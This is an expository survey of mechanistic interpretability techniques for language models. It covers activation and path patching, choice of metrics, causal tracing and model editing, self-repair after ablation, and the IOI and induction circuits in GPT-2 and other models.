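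Probability also cannot fall below zero, which makes it harder to detect heads that lower the probability of the right name. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which for these harmful heads meant −0.027 or lower. On their corrupted prompts the right name had a mean probability of only 0.03, so even a head that reduced it to zero would barely qualify. One of the two negative name movers scored −0.022 and went undetected. With three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, the probability fell to 0.0005 and neither was detected. The logit difference detected both heads in both cases.

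The choice of measure can also change where a computation appears to happen. In the factual recall experiments, Zhang and Nanda compared the summed effects at the last token of the subject with those at its middle tokens. With swapped words, the last token had 4.33 times the effect by probability but 1.22 times by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token had the larger effect by probability and the smaller effect by logit difference.

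The logit difference can make damage to the model look like recovery. A corrupted run often strongly favours the wrong answer, and a patch that simply damages the model will make its output more uniform, which lowers the wrong answer's score. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the model's full probability distribution differs from its distribution on the clean prompt. It suits behaviours without a single right and wrong answer, and it counts changes in both directions, but it also picks up changes unrelated to the task. Accuracy is less useful for finding components because a component's contribution only shows up if it raises the right answer above the alternatives. These measures take little compute once the model has run, so Heimersheim and Nanda suggest comparing several. They trust the logit difference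 most when the results differ.

### Restoring and damaging

So far the patches have restored clean activations in a corrupted run, which researchers call denoising. Researchers can also patch a corrupted activation into a clean run, which they call noising even when it involves no random noise. Denoising tests whether a clean activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether the behaviour needs that activation.

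The two can give opposite results. Take two components, A and B, that feed into the output. In one circuit the answer is right only if both are clean (AND), and in the other it is right if at least one is (OR):

| A | B | Answer with AND | Answer with OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Right | Right |
| Clean | Corrupted | Wrong | Right |
| Corrupted | Clean | Wrong | Right |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | Wrong | Wrong |

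Denoising starts from the bottom row, where both A and B are corrupted. Restoring A alone moves to the second row, where the OR circuit gives the right answer but the AND circuit still gives the wrong one, so A appears irrelevant to the AND circuit. Noising starts from the top row, where both are intact. Damaging A alone moves to the third row, where the AND circuit fails, which shows that A matters there, but the OR circuit still gives the right answer because B is enough. Patching one component at a time in only one direction will therefore miss one of these arrangements completely.

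In transformers, two heads that can each supply the answer act roughly like an OR gate, and a neuron that depends on information from two tokens acts as an AND gate. Heimersheim and Nanda give an invented example of an AND gate, in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". The corrupted prompts consist of random words. Noising shows that the model depends on both words, the head, and the neuron, while denoising finds only the neuron.

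Denoising the neuron works because its clean output already includes the results of everything before it. Successful denoising therefore finds a set of components that cuts across all the necessary routes, but not the whole circuit, because the components that supplied them with information can remain corrupted. Real effects are a matter of degree, and Heimersheim and Nanda note that denoising tends to be less sensitive than noising. A small difference between the prompts helps with both, since denoising then has less to restore and noising does less damage. Zhang and Nanda's comparisons used only denoising, so they don't show how noising would behave.

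### From coarse to fine

An investigation usually begins with the residual stream, because a single patch there replaces everything that earlier layers have written at one position. Repeating the patch at every layer and position produces a map of its effect on the output. Two corners of the map are predictable, since patching a token's position before the first layer amounts to changing the token in the prompt, and patching the last position after the last layer copies the answer. The useful results are between these corners, where the effect moves from one position to another.

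*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) ran such a sweep for the IOI task in GPT-2 small, using 30 pairs of prompts that differed only in the names. Each pair required 180 patches (12 layers × 15 positions). Restoring the residual stream at the correct name helped at every layer. Restoring it at the repeated name had a strongly negative effect in the early layers, but this faded by the middle of the network. The last position mattered only in layers 10 and 11 (counting from 0).

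Since the answer appeared at the last position, Munigety next patched the heads there one at a time. Head 9 in layer 9 had a recovery of 1.02, so its output alone restored slightly more than the full logit difference. Head 6 in layer 9 and head 0 in layer 10 had the next highest recoveries, and these three heads are the name movers. Head 7 in layer 10, one of the two negative name movers, had a strongly negative recovery. Munigety mislabels it as a backup head.

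Finding these heads took about seven minutes on an ordinary processor. Head 9 in layer 9 still had a recovery of 0.96 with the sentence reworded. The result is a useful check on the method because the circuit was already known. However, GPT-2 small has only 144 heads, and each patch requires another run of the model. For large models, researchers often use gradient-based estimates to decide which components to patch.

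When Zhang and Nanda swept over heads with a different corruption, they found only part of the same circuit. They took this as a sign that the original discovery had depended on path patching and a lot of manual inspection.

### Controls

A high recovery could mean that a component performs the step the researcher has in mind, that the patch carried the answer over from the other prompt, or that patching any similar set of components would have worked. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel (2026) used several controls to separate these possibilities.

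The task is to continue a pattern of arbitrary words in which the third word repeats either the first (ABA) or the second (ABB). Gemma 2-2B completes an ABA pattern correctly 17% of the time after one example and 99% of the time after ten. Earlier research had found three groups of heads that seem to work out roles such as "first word", infer whether the rule is ABA or ABB, and retrieve the right word. Copying these heads' outputs from a ten-example prompt into a one-example prompt raised accuracy from 17% to 88%.

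Wessel also patched a prompt with no examples. Without a patch, the model followed the ABA rule 1% of the time. Copying the outputs of 16 of the 208 heads, 7 rule-inferring and 9 retrieval, raised this to 56%, while copying from random heads outside the circuit left it below 1%. The retrieval heads alone gave 18%, which suggests that the full patch did more than copy over a finished answer. With the same prompt, the model repeated the first word when the activations came from an ABA prompt and the second when they came from an ABB prompt.

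A stricter control tests whether the heads carry the rule or particular words. Wessel took activations from prompts that followed the same rule but had no words in common with the target, so a patch that only carried over an answer word would supply the wrong one. In Llama 3.1-8B, patching the rule-inferring heads in a one-example ABA prompt gave 83% accuracy whether or not the words matched. But the patch with different words had only 69% of the effect of the matched one in Gemma, and 52% in Qwen 3-4B, which suggests that part of the effect in those two models depends on the particular words.

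In a related experiment, Wessel computed a single vector from the heads' average outputs on ten-example prompts and added it to the residual stream. This raised accuracy on prompts without examples from 1% to 86%. Random vectors of the same length gave 0.5%, so a disturbance of that size is not enough to raise accuracy.

Not every experiment needs all of these controls, but patching random components of the same kind takes little extra work, and testing on new prompts guards against a result that depends on a few sentences. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends both unrelated patches and held-out prompts.

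### Tracing facts, and the dispute over editing

The best-known use of patching outside the IOI task is Meng and colleagues' search for where GPT-2 XL stores facts. They gave the model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". They corrupted the subject, "The Space Needle", with noise, then restored individual clean activations to see which ones made the model answer "Seattle" again.

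Averaged over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream only at layer 15 of the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. A further test held the MLPs at their corrupted values while restoring the stream before them. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped, which suggests that the effect of restoring those layers had passed through the MLPs.

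Meng and colleagues concluded that middle-layer MLPs look up facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. To test this, they developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which treats an MLP's second weight matrix as a memory that returns a value vector when given a key vector. ROME takes the key that the model produces for "Space Needle", searches for a value that makes the model answer "Paris", and changes the matrix so that it returns this value for that key. On a standard set of 10,000 test facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) extended the approach to many facts at once and again used tracing, on GPT-J, to choose which layers to edit.

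Part of the sharp localisation may be due to the tracing method, since Meng and colleagues not only added noise but also restored several neighbouring MLP layers together. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring each layer separately and adding up the effects. Restoring three, five and ten layers together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the summed effects. Individual layers showed only a weak peak. The layers may well work together, but then the result applies to the group rather than to the layer at its centre.

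In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that a fact's tracing effect at a layer barely predicted how well an edit there worked, although ROME's success had seemed to confirm the traced location. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at several layers. Existing methods edited layers 4 to 9, but many facts had their largest tracing effects at other layers. If tracing showed where to edit, larger tracing effects would go with more successful edits. The correlation between the two was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

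One reason for caution is that the edits almost always worked. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found similar results with other editing methods and other measures of success, including whether an edit carried over to paraphrases and left similar facts alone. They also tried erasing or strengthening a fact instead of replacing it. The relationship was strongest when they trained the model to give the right answer despite the noise that tracing uses, but even then tracing explained only about 3% more of the variance.

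In Hase and colleagues' view, tracing shows where information is during a normal run, and editing shows where a change can alter the output. Layers add to a shared stream, so an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They do not conclude that tracing is wrong, and they credit it with drawing attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better than at other tokens.

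An edit's success is weak evidence of where a behaviour is located if edits can also work in places the model doesn't normally use. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tested this with truthfulness in Alpaca-7B. Earlier work had used probes to choose 16 of the model's 1,024 heads and had made its answers more truthful by adding a fixed vector to each. With this simple edit, the chosen heads worked far better than random ones. Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Editing the 16 chosen heads now worked about as well as fine-tuning across the whole model, but editing 16 random heads often worked just as well. Five of 24 randomly picked heads were as effective when edited alone, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

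The study covers one behaviour in one model, and it tests heads chosen by probing rather than patching. Still, it weakens both ROME's evidence for the traced location and the argument against tracing that it predicts editing success poorly. It also shows why edits at random control locations should be optimised as much as edits at the location under test, since with the weaker edit the random heads had seemed to confirm the hypothesis.

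*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) finds that tracing can identify the right region on average without determining the best layer. The paper compares two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, which generate text by filling in masked tokens over several steps, with two conventional left-to-right models of similar size. In all four, noise-based tracing pointed to early and middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject, although the peaks were weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models. Edits also worked best in that general region.

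Despite the shared location, edits to longer answers failed much more often in the diffusion models, although edits to one-token answers succeeded in both kinds of model. The longer edits failed because Park and Jo had optimised each edit with the whole answer masked, whereas during generation the model also had to continue from partly filled-in answers. Including those intermediate states in the optimisation restored much of the lost performance. Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by measuring editing success at different layers directly, rather than relying on tracing.

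## When other components make up for a removed one

In GPT-2 small, three name mover heads write the right name to the output on the IOI task, but when Wang and colleagues removed all three at once by mean ablation, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They searched again for heads that write directly to the logits and found new ones, which normally contribute little to the right answer. They called the eight strongest backup name mover heads. In the intact model, four of these resemble name movers, two copy both names equally, and two mainly copy the repeated name, which is the wrong answer.

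Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how backup heads compensate for removed name movers in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. On their prompts, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, a drop of 11%, while the backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they repeated the removal but held the backup heads at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, which shows that the backup heads' response helps preserve the logit difference.

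### Measuring self-repair

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. They measure it as the gap between a component's direct effect and the total effect of ablating it. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit directly, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.3. Other parts of the model have made up for 0.7, or 70%. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, write this as

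self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect = −0.3 − (−1.0) = 0.7

The example assumes that the replacement value adds nothing to the logit, which is roughly true of values from unrelated text. The result is the compensation minus any disruption that removing the head causes in later computations. If that disruption lowered the logit by another 0.4, the compensation must have been 1.1 to give the same result. The result is negative when the disruption is larger than the compensation.

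### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" uses 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, it replaces the output of one whole attention or MLP layer at the last position with that layer's output on other prompts. It then compares every later layer's direct effect on the top-ranked token before and after the replacement. Removing a layer should lower the token's logit by at least the layer's direct effect, since the removal can also disrupt later computations. For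 most layers and prompts, the logit fell by less. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 increased the direct effect of attention layer 20. The paper calls this compensation the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

Late MLP layers also compensated in a different way. In the intact model they lowered the logit of the top-ranked token, and they lowered it less when the attention layer promoting that token was removed. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The response was most regular after ablations at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance in later layers' direct effects and came almost entirely from the MLPs.

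McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show why these responses are easy to confuse. Suppose one component writes a signal x and a later one cancels it by writing −x. Removing the first leaves the output unchanged because the signal never reached the output. If instead the later component writes nothing while the first one works, but writes x when the first is removed, the output is unchanged because the later component has replaced the signal. An experimenter who measures only the drop in output sees zero in both cases.

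### Rescaling and erasure

Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair also occurs for single heads on ordinary text. They replaced each head's output in Pythia-1B with its output on unrelated text, using one million tokens, and ran similar tests on other models, including GPT-2 and Llama. For each head, they looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Self-repair occurred for many heads in later layers, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, the right answer scored higher without the head. A few heads had large direct effects that bore no clear relation to how much removing them hurt the model's predictions.

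Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation, whose divisor S grows with the length of the residual stream. A head's output often points in much the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it tends to shrink S to a smaller value, S′. This amplifies all the remaining logits:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the right token's logit is 12, the head's direct effect is 1.0, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 12 − 1.02 × 1.0, or −0.78. Normalisation has offset 22% of the direct effect, even though no other component changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They treat this figure as a rough guide, partly because they had to cap extreme values to calculate it. Rescaling affects the logit difference less. The same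 rescaling adds only 0.07 to a logit difference of 3.5, compared with 0.24 to the logit of 12.

The other mechanism Rushing and Nanda identified is anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit, and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7. The pair contributes 0.3. Without the head, the neuron subtracts nothing, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1.0. A small number of neurons in the last MLP layer often accounted for much of the repair, and many of them fit this pattern. For one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 offset at least a tenth of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons involved depend on the text. In a test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens.

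Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. They also speculated that many heads can do the same job, and that the first to do it changes the residual stream so that later heads don't repeat it. As evidence, they gave the backup heads the residual stream that name movers normally read, and the backups began to copy names. But heads that carry out basic steps, such as copying information from the previous token, did not seem to have backups.

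### Opposition that was there all along

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that much apparent self-repair is a response already present in the intact model. A standard ablation compares only two states, so it cannot distinguish a component that switches on when a signal disappears from one that always responds in proportion to the signal. They therefore varied the signal in steps.

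Their main task asks a model whether a statement is true or false. They pair each true statement with a false one that differs in a single detail, and record the activation of an important neuron on both. Suppose it is 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. The midpoint is 3, and each value lies 2 away from it. Setting the neuron to a value v while the model reads the true statement then corresponds to a dose of

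λ = (v − 3) / 2

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron as it was. A dose of 0 removes whatever distinguishes the two statements, and −1 swaps in the value from the false statement. Zero ablation sets v to 0, which gives a dose of −1.5, so it would push the model towards the wrong answer rather than just remove the signal. Mean ablation gives a dose close to 0 on average but not on every prompt. For one of the IOI name movers, the dose fell outside the range from −1 to +1 on 40% of prompt pairs.

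At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later component contributed to the right answer, by patching in its activation from the partner prompt. The contribution roughly followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that does not depend on the dose λ, and γ is the slope. For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B, the fitted line on true statements was −0.33 − 0.73λ. The neuron lowered the right answer's lead by 1.06 in the intact model (λ = 1) and by only 0.33 at a dose of 0. An ablation study would count the difference of 0.73 as self-repair, although the neuron followed the same line at both doses. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay.

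Across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 68 of 81 later components had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The proportion may not hold elsewhere, because the researchers chose components that promote or suppress words related to truth. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 across models. A curve through the same three points predicted them better, so the straight line is an approximation. The gradual response is still evidence against a mechanism that turns on only after damage.

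Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response in these experiments, much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate would suggest. The two results are compatible, because swapping one signal for another does not necessarily shrink the residual stream the way removing one does.

For the IOI task, Ahmad and colleagues changed the dose of two of the three name movers, pairing each sentence with a copy in which the two names are swapped. Seven of the ten circuit heads in later layers followed the law, all with negative slopes. One of the negative name movers had the steepest slope, −0.89, and five backup heads had slopes between −0.13 and −0.02. Lowering the dose from its level in the intact model to 0 would add about 0.31 to the right name's lead through the five backup heads together, and 0.89 through the negative name mover alone. By this measure, most of the apparent repair came from a head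 that suppressed the right name less.

This account is more compatible with the older reading than the word "counterweight" suggests. A negative slope means that a head contributes more as the name movers' signal weakens, but the head need not have opposed the right answer in the intact model. Gong and colleagues found that the eight backups together contributed +0.57 in the intact model, so as a group they were already helping. One could describe their increase as a released counterweight or as a backup that responds gradually. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that their results don't rule out components that are inactive in the intact model and respond only to ablation. But their evidence undermines using a response after ablation to infer a mechanism that exists to repair damage.

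Components often contribute against the predicted token. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) added up the contributions of individual MLP neurons and attention channels (single entries in a head's internal output) in 18 models. The contributions against the predicted token totalled a median of seven times the net contribution. For example, 8 in favour and 7 against would leave a net of 1.

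Ahmad and colleagues cite this as a concurrent finding, but it supports their account only loosely. Oskin found that the opposition was spread over thousands of components and was much the same for tokens that were not in contention, whereas a counterweight has to respond to a particular signal. Oskin's ablation test on a model with GPT-2 small's architecture is more relevant here. Removing the largest contributors lowered the predicted token's logit by only 42 to 50% of the sum of their contributions.

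### Interpreting a small drop

A small drop after ablation is not proof that a component is irrelevant. Comparing it with the direct effect narrows down the possibilities:

| Direct effect | Drop when ablated | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | Little self-repair, or repair that damage elsewhere cancels |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | Other components made up for 0.7 |
| 0 | 1.0 | The component works through later ones |
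| 0 | 0 | The component is irrelevant, or it is an inactive backup |

Testing components one at a time cannot always distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Gong and colleagues prove that the two can have identical activations, gradients and ablation effects in the intact model. A researcher can tell them apart only after removing whatever the backup would replace. On the IOI task, ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

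Researchers can't test every group of heads, since even GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs and nearly half a million groups of three. Gong and colleagues instead start from a set of heads known to matter. They ablate each remaining head twice, once with that set present and once with it removed, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows. A randomly chosen IOI backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure fell to 40% when they instead removed three other heads whose loss did similar damage, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing. The method is less proven elsewhere, since the growth in effect had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with directly measured repair over 12 further tests covering several kinds of head.

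Removing larger groups can also give confusing results. When Oskin removed components in order of their contribution, removing more of them restored an answer that removing fewer had changed on 11 to 28% of predictions, depending on the model. This is a reason to test several group sizes, with random groups of the same size as a control.

Rushing and Nanda think researchers can still find circuits by ablation. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so partial repair will rarely hide an important one completely. Researchers may still wrongly include or exclude borderline components. To limit the side effects of an ablation, they suggest avoiding zero ablation, holding the normalisation fixed, or changing only selected paths out of a component instead of its whole output.

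## Following an effect along particular paths

Patching a whole head shows how much the head matters, but not how its influence reaches the output. Suppose replacing a head's output lowers the logit difference by 1.0. The head might raise the logit for "Mary" directly, or it might change where a later head attends. It might also have several effects that partly cancel, such as adding 1.5 through one later head and subtracting 0.5 through another. Patching the whole head gives the same drop of 1.0 in each case.

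Path patching can tell them apart by changing a head's output only for one chosen part of the model, while the rest still receives the original output.

### The algorithm, pass by pass

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in their study of the IOI task. It needs an original prompt, a second prompt that supplies replacement activations, a sender head and a receiver. The receiver can be an input to one or more later heads, or the final residual stream, from which the model computes the logits. For the Mary and John sentence, the second prompt contains three unrelated names. The method uses four runs:

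1. Run the model on the second prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the original prompt and save those activations too.
3. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from the second prompt. Freeze all other heads at their original outputs, but let the MLPs and normalisation steps recompute. Record the input that the receiver would now get.
4. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the receiver's input to the recorded value. Let everything after the receiver recompute, and compare the logit difference with the original one.

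Freezing the other heads in the third run prevents the sender from affecting the receiver through heads in between. In the fourth run nothing is frozen, so the change in the receiver spreads through the later layers as it normally would. If the receiver is the final residual stream, there are no later layers, and the result is the sender's direct effect on the logits.

"Direct" has a looser meaning here than in mediation analysis, because the MLPs are recomputed. A direct path from sender to receiver may run through any number of MLPs, but not through another head.

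Suppose the logit difference is 3.5, and patching the whole sender head lowers it to 2.3, an effect of 1.2. If patching only the path from that head to the name movers' queries lowers it to 2.5, that path alone has an effect of 1.0.

### Queries, keys and values

A head computes its queries, keys and values from the same residual stream, but path patching can change one of them and leave the other two alone. For a head that attends from the final "to":

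- Changing the **query** at "to" changes which earlier positions the head attends to.
- Changing the **key** at an earlier position, such as "Mary", changes how much attention that position gets.
- Changing the **value** at an earlier position leaves the attention weights as they were but changes what the head copies from there.

In many newer models, several heads share one set of keys, so changing a key would affect all of them. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) studies a model that processes images and text, in which four heads share each set of keys. To change the keys for only one head, the method recomputes that head's attention scores with the replacement keys, while the other three keep using the original ones.

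### Giving every path its own input

Wang and colleagues' algorithm tests links between a sender and its receivers. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the idea to any set of paths from input to output. Paths overlap, so a change to a shared activation affects all the paths that use it. To separate the paths, the method copies every part of the graph whose output goes to more than one place, repeating this until each path has its own copy of the input. If all the copies are equal, the expanded graph gives the same output as the original network.

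A network with two functions and a residual stream is enough to show how this works:

output = f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x

There are four paths from x to the output, so the expanded version has four inputs:

output = f1(f0(x₃) + x₂) + f0(x₁) + x₀

Let f0(x) = 2x and f1(x) = x². With every input at 1, the output is (2 + 1)² + 2 + 1 = 12. Now change the input from 1 to 0 on chosen paths only:

| Paths whose input changes to 0 | Calculation | Output | Change |
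|---|---|---|---|
| x → f0 → f1 → output | (0 + 1)² + 2 + 1 | 4 | −8 |
| x → f1 → output | (2 + 0)² + 2 + 1 | 7 | −5 |
| Both of the above | (0 + 0)² + 2 + 1 | 3 | −9 |
| x → f0 → output | (2 + 1)² + 0 + 1 | 10 | −2 |
| Both paths through f0 | (0 + 1)² + 0 + 1 | 2 | −10 |

The last row gives the result of ordinary patching of f0. Path patching splits the change of −10 into −8 through f1 and −2 directly to the output.

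The effects of the two paths into f1 do not add up in this way. Removing the paths separately changes the output by −8 and −5, a total of −13, but removing both changes it by only −9. Squaring 2 + 1 gives 4 + 1 + 4, where the second 4 is a cross term that exists only when both inputs are present. Removing either input removes the cross term, so adding the two effects counts it twice. Adding the effects of restoring each input separately leaves the cross term out. Starting from 3, restoring the path through f0 adds 4 and restoring the skip path adds 1, but restoring both adds 9.

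*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same thing happens in ordinary activation patching. The effect of damaging a component equals the effect of restoring it plus an interaction term. The size of this term depends on how far changing the prompt moves the component, how far it moves everything that bypasses the component, and how curved the later computation is. In the example these are 2, 1 and 2 (the second derivative of x²), and their product is the missing 4. Every head in a transformer has a bypass, because the residual stream carries information around it.

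How much this matters depends on the prompts. For the IOI task in GPT-2 small, Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all heads by the effect of damaging them and again by the effect of restoring them. The two rankings correlated at 0.92 when the paired prompts only swapped the two names, but at 0.51 when the second prompt had three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation fell as low as 0.15. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, found a similar interaction in OLMo-2 models. They copied a model's representation of an instruction into a prompt that lacked the instruction. Copying it at two layers together helped more than the two single-layer gains added up.

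Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use the expanded graph to test claims about which paths matter. They feed a different input to every path that should not matter under the hypothesis and check whether the output stays the same. This corresponds to what Pearl called a path-specific effect. A doctor cannot make a drug act through only one of the routes by which it affects a patient, but researchers can change a network's input along only some paths by copying the input.

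All the altered paths receive the same replacement input. If three identical components feed into an average, a shared replacement produces the average the network would normally compute for that input, while three different replacements could produce one that never occurs in normal use.

### Tracing the IOI circuit backwards

Wang and colleagues started from the logits and worked backwards, using the heads they found at each stage as the receivers for the next. They averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

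When the final residual stream was the receiver, only a few heads in the last layers had large effects. These were the three name movers, which copy the name they attend to, and the two negative name movers, which lower that name's score.

Wang and colleagues next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". They set aside the name movers' values, which seemed only to carry the name to copy. They also set aside the keys, because a position can only contain information from earlier in the sentence, and at "Mary" no name has occurred twice yet. This left the queries at the final "to". Using path patching, they found four heads, two in layer 7 and two in layer 8, with a strong effect through these queries. Patching all four paths at once made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They named the four heads S-inhibition heads, where S stands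 for the subject, "John".

The S-inhibition heads attend from "to" to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. They could be passing on the name to avoid, the position to avoid, or both. To separate these signals, Wang and colleagues replaced the four heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. For example, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" still repeats "John", but the first "John" is now where "Mary" used to be. The name signal is still right for the original sentence, while the position signal points to the wrong place. The logit differences after patching were:

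| Name signal | Position signal correct | Position signal reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From unrelated names | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these results with an average error of 7% of the normal logit difference:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each signal counts as 1 when correct and −1 when reversed, and the name signal counts as 0 when it comes from unrelated names. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. The position seems to be relative, such as "the same name occurred ten tokens ago", because taking the outputs from sentences with a longer opening left the logit difference almost unchanged.

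The S-inhibition heads don't attend to the first "John", so they must get its position from other heads. Wang and colleagues found four such heads by path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values at the second "John". Two of them, which they called duplicate token heads, attend from the second "John" to the first. The other two attend to the token just after the first "John", as induction heads do. Replacing the outputs of these four heads with ones that carried a different position lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as doing the same to the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but not the position had less than 8% of that effect, so the four heads supply the position signal and hardly any of the name signal.

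The two duplicate token heads also affected the S-inhibition heads' keys, but in the opposite direction. Patching a whole duplicate token head would have shown only the net effect.

The last paths traced lead to the induction heads' keys at the token after the first "John". Two earlier heads have a clear effect along these paths, and both attend mainly to the previous token. They mark that position as following "John", which lets the induction heads find it when the name occurs again.

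The circuit first detects that "John" has occurred before, then passes the position and name to the final "to", steers the name movers away from "John", and finally copies "Mary". The search covered only attention heads, although the model also needs the MLPs after the first layer to do the task. It also missed the backup heads, which became visible only after the name movers were removed.

The results also depended on the direction of patching. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that restoring a single duplicate token head or previous token head has almost no effect, because these heads depend on others being active at the same time. Wang and colleagues identified these heads by damaging paths in an intact run.

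Researchers have since used similar searches on larger models. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) applies path patching to single steps of written reasoning. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) studies prompts in which box R contains a rabbit and box S a sock, and someone then swaps the contents, so that box R contains the sock. The results suggest that the model leaves the original descriptions in place, rather than rewriting its record of each box after the swap, and works out where to look only when it has to answer.

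Oh and Demberg traced five groups of heads backwards, alternating between queries and values. In one group, replacing only the attention pattern with one from a prompt that required looking where the rabbit was raised the logit of "rabbit" by 6.79. A control that changed the objects but not the place to look raised the new object's logit by 0.26. After pruning, 38 of Gemma-2-9B's 672 heads were enough to produce the right object 89% of the time, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size.

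At each stage, the search kept a fixed number of heads, between 10 and 50, so it would have returned a group even if no head mattered much. Pruning removed all ten heads in the earliest group. Oh and Demberg suggest that the information those heads carry may already be in the residual stream.

### How much the standard account of induction leaves out

Induction heads continue patterns that occurred earlier in the text. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 confidently predicts "athan", because "athan" followed "N" earlier. Elhage and colleagues had explained this with two heads. At the first "athan", a previous token head records that the preceding token was "N". At the second "N", an induction head uses that record to attend to "athan" and copies it.

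Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues turned this account into a claim about paths. The induction head's query should depend only on the current token, its key only on the previous token head's output, and its value only on the token it copies. They tested the claim on 100,000 web texts, using a model with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. One first-layer head was a previous token head, and two second-layer heads were induction heads.

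They replaced the input on all other paths into the induction heads with unrelated text. They then measured how much the loss changed on each token, where loss is the penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability. The score was

proportion explained = 1 − (average change in loss / average change when all paths through the induction heads are replaced)

The denominator was 0.702. A score of 100% would mean that the loss stayed the same on every token. The standard account scored 28.2%, and three additions improved it:

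| Account | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| Standard account | 28.2% |
| Adding first-layer heads that attend to their own position | 48.6% |
| Adding recent tokens to the pattern | 55.2% |
| Adding a tendency to repeat earlier words | 73.5% |

When a first-layer head attends to its own position, it writes a transformed copy of the current token into the residual stream. The induction heads used this copy as well as the original. They also matched longer patterns, using information from up to three recent tokens.

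The largest remaining gap came from one of the two induction heads, which also showed a behavior that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues called parroting. The head seemed to attend to words that tend to recur and raise their scores, whether or not the text before them matched. They found this by marking the tokens on which the loss had changed most, many of which were names that had appeared before, such as "Newport".

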